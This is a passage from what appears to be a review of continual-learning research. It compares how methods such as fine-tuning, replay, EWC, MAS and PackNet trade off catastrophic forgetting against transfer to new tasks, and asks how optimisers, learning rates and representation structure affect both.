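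They also trained networks on the same sequence with one task left out. Just after that task, networks that had learned it scored 12 to 23 points higher on it in probe accuracy than networks that had skipped it, depending on the task. By the end of the sequence, the advantage had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points. The knowledge that survived from an old task seemed to be mostly what the other tasks also taught. So although the probes in the earlier work of Davari and colleagues lost less than six points on CIFAR-10, that small drop could still be most of what the old task added.

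To measure how much forgetting harms performance on new tasks, they saved a copy of the network after every task and trained one probe on the combined features of all the copies. The network was trained exactly as in ordinary fine-tuning, but the saved copies preserved the features from earlier tasks. After the first task, accuracy on the unseen task improved by 27.4 per cent with the saved copies and by 9.3 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. The combined features have many more dimensions, which could have helped the probe, but reducing the number of dimensions did not change the conclusion.

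Preventing forgetting does not always bring this benefit. The table shows average accuracy immediately after learning each task and total gain on the unseen task over random weights, both measured with linear probes. MAS penalises changes to important weights, much as EWC does, and PackNet reserves a separate set of weights for each task.

| Method | Accuracy just after learning (per cent) | Gain on unseen task (points) |
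|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Saved copies | 86.4 | 36.5 |
| Replay | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| MAS | 79.2 | 25.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 85.2 | 32.1 |
| PackNet | 79.2 | 19.5 |

PackNet forgot nothing but gained least on the unseen task. Hess and colleagues suggest that the features it learns for one task are of little use to another because each task has a separate mask. Replay and MAS reduced relative forgetting without clearly improving transfer, possibly because they also learned less from each task. Learning without Forgetting kept its learning accuracy nearly as high as that of ordinary fine-tuning and transferred better.

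The same trade-off applies to training settings. If a lower learning rate preserves old features by learning fewer new ones, it may, like MAS, not improve transfer. The useful settings would be those that preserve more features while performing equally well on the new task, but Hess and colleagues compared methods and did not vary the optimiser, learning rate or batch size.

### Forgetting and forward transfer

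Forward transfer is the help that earlier training gives to learning a later task. Past studies often measured it by the network's accuracy on the new task after training on that task, and found that methods which reduced forgetting also reduced transfer. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, argue that this measure is unfair because a method that restricts changes to the weights will learn the new task less well even if the features it starts with are excellent.

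They therefore froze the features before each new task and trained a temporary linear classifier on 5 to 100 images per class. The methods they compared included ordinary fine-tuning, replay, A-GEM and training on all earlier data. They also tested FOMAML, which trains a network so that a few updates on some examples of a task improve its performance on other examples from the same task.

The table gives the rank correlation between retention and transfer when the classifier had ten images per class. The CLEAR tasks contain photographs of the same classes taken in different years, while in the others each task has new classes.

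| Tasks | From random weights | From pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100, tasks of 20 classes | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| CLEAR10 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| CLEAR100 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Split ImageNet | 0.85 | – |

Methods that forgot less generally transferred better. This can be reconciled with Zhang and colleagues' findings, because a rank correlation shows only whether the order agrees, and the methods they tested on TinyImageNet also ranked similarly on both measures. The researchers disagree more about whether a small improvement in features matters than about the data.

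Some of the correlation may come from the data each method could use. FOMAML and the method that trained on all earlier data forgot little and transferred well, but they also saw many more examples during every task. Hess and colleagues point out that training on tasks together can improve features independently of forgetting, because the network must distinguish each class from a wider variety of others.

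EWC is a cleaner comparison because it stores no old images. On Split CIFAR-10, it reduced forgetting from 32.1 to 22.0 points, and accuracy on the next task with ten images per class rose from 71.6 to 74.3 per cent. A simpler penalty that treated all weights alike gave 26.4 points of forgetting and 72.7 per cent accuracy. The differences in next-task accuracy are small compared with the uncertainty of about two points in each value.

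Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of replay while keeping the method the same. Storing more examples usually reduced forgetting and improved transfer. Zhang and colleagues saw no such gain from storing 2,000 examples instead of 1,000. They found that replay improved features significantly only when the stored set was of the same order of magnitude as the full training data.

The networks that forgot less tended to have more diverse features. The diversity score is high when features spread widely across classes but vary little within each class, which makes the classes easy for a linear classifier to separate. For networks trained from random weights, the score's rank correlation with retention was about 0.8 on CLEAR100 and Split ImageNet but only 0.31 to 0.46 on the other four datasets, so diversity only partly explains the benefit.

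None of this evidence tests the effect of training settings. Chen and colleagues tried four learning rates and chose the one that gave the best accuracy on newly learned tasks. This was 0.01 for every method except one, which used 0.001 and trained the output layer alone before training the whole network. Starting from a model pretrained on ImageNet, that method transferred better than FOMAML, although it forgot slightly more of the new task sequence. It had also retained more of ImageNet, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains the better transfer.

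The lower learning rate could explain this retention as easily as the extra stage of training. If so, the advice of Zhang and colleagues would apply only to networks that start from random weights. A pretrained network already has broadly useful features, and a high rate may destroy more of them than the new tasks can replace. Zhang and colleagues list pretrained networks as an important case they did not study.

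### Measuring both in the same sweep

*The Importance of Being Lazy* comes closer to testing this claim directly, because it measures both forgetting and new-task accuracy across the same range of training regimes. On Split CIFAR-10, the regime with the highest new-task accuracy did not have the least forgetting.

Its TinyImageNet results are more favourable to the claim. Forgetting also fell at the richest settings with 20 tasks of ten classes, the same split that Zhang and colleagues used. A high learning rate may therefore have improved both features and retention for Zhang and colleagues because their tasks were similar enough to share features, and it may have the opposite effect on less similar tasks.

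The evidence is indirect, because the experiments measured accuracy on newly learned tasks rather than transfer to tasks outside the sequence. They also did not isolate the effect of the learning rate, and they cannot test the other two parts of the recipe.

Pascanu and colleagues compared optimisers on both forgetting and features. Networks trained with Shampoo retained more than those trained with Adam on pairs of digits, and their features overlapped less between classes. This smaller overlap should mean that training on new digits disturbs the old ones less.

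The features trained with Shampoo also had a lower effective rank, meaning they varied mainly in fewer directions. This may reduce interference between known classes, but it could leave less information for a new task that depends on other distinctions. Pascanu and colleagues did not measure transfer to unseen tasks, so they cannot tell whether these features were better in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

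None of these studies varies the optimiser, learning rate and batch size while measuring both forgetting and transfer to unseen tasks. Researchers could do this with a simple experiment that repeats the TinyImageNet sweep and records average accuracy, accuracy just after each task, and representation quality for every run. Each optimiser would need its own range of learning rates, and each batch size would need enough steps to reach the same new-task performance. Repeating the sweep on less similar tasks would show whether any link between low forgetting and good representations depends on features that the tasks share.

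### Can better features reduce forgetting?

Retention and good features could also be correlated because good features make a network less likely to forget. Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* by comparing networks with different internal organisation. A network with a unified, factored representation represents each regularity in the data once and keeps separate regularities apart, so a single update can change everything that depends on one regularity in a coordinated way. A network with a fractured, entangled representation stores pieces of the same regularity in several places and mixes them with unrelated regularities.

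Lehman and Stanley found that networks with unified representations forgot substantially less when fine-tuned repeatedly on variations that fitted how those representations were organised. They did not change the fine-tuning algorithm or the architecture. Fresh networks trained to imitate the unified representations also forgot less, so some other property of the original networks is less likely to be the cause.

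The benefit depended on new tasks that suited the representation, so it does not show that such networks resist forgetting in general. It still suggests how a setting used early in training could affect retention much later. If a high learning rate on the first task produced well-organised features, later tasks might cause less forgetting even at the same learning rate. Zhang and colleagues used one rate for the whole sequence, so their experiment cannot separate this benefit from any damage the high rate does on later tasks.
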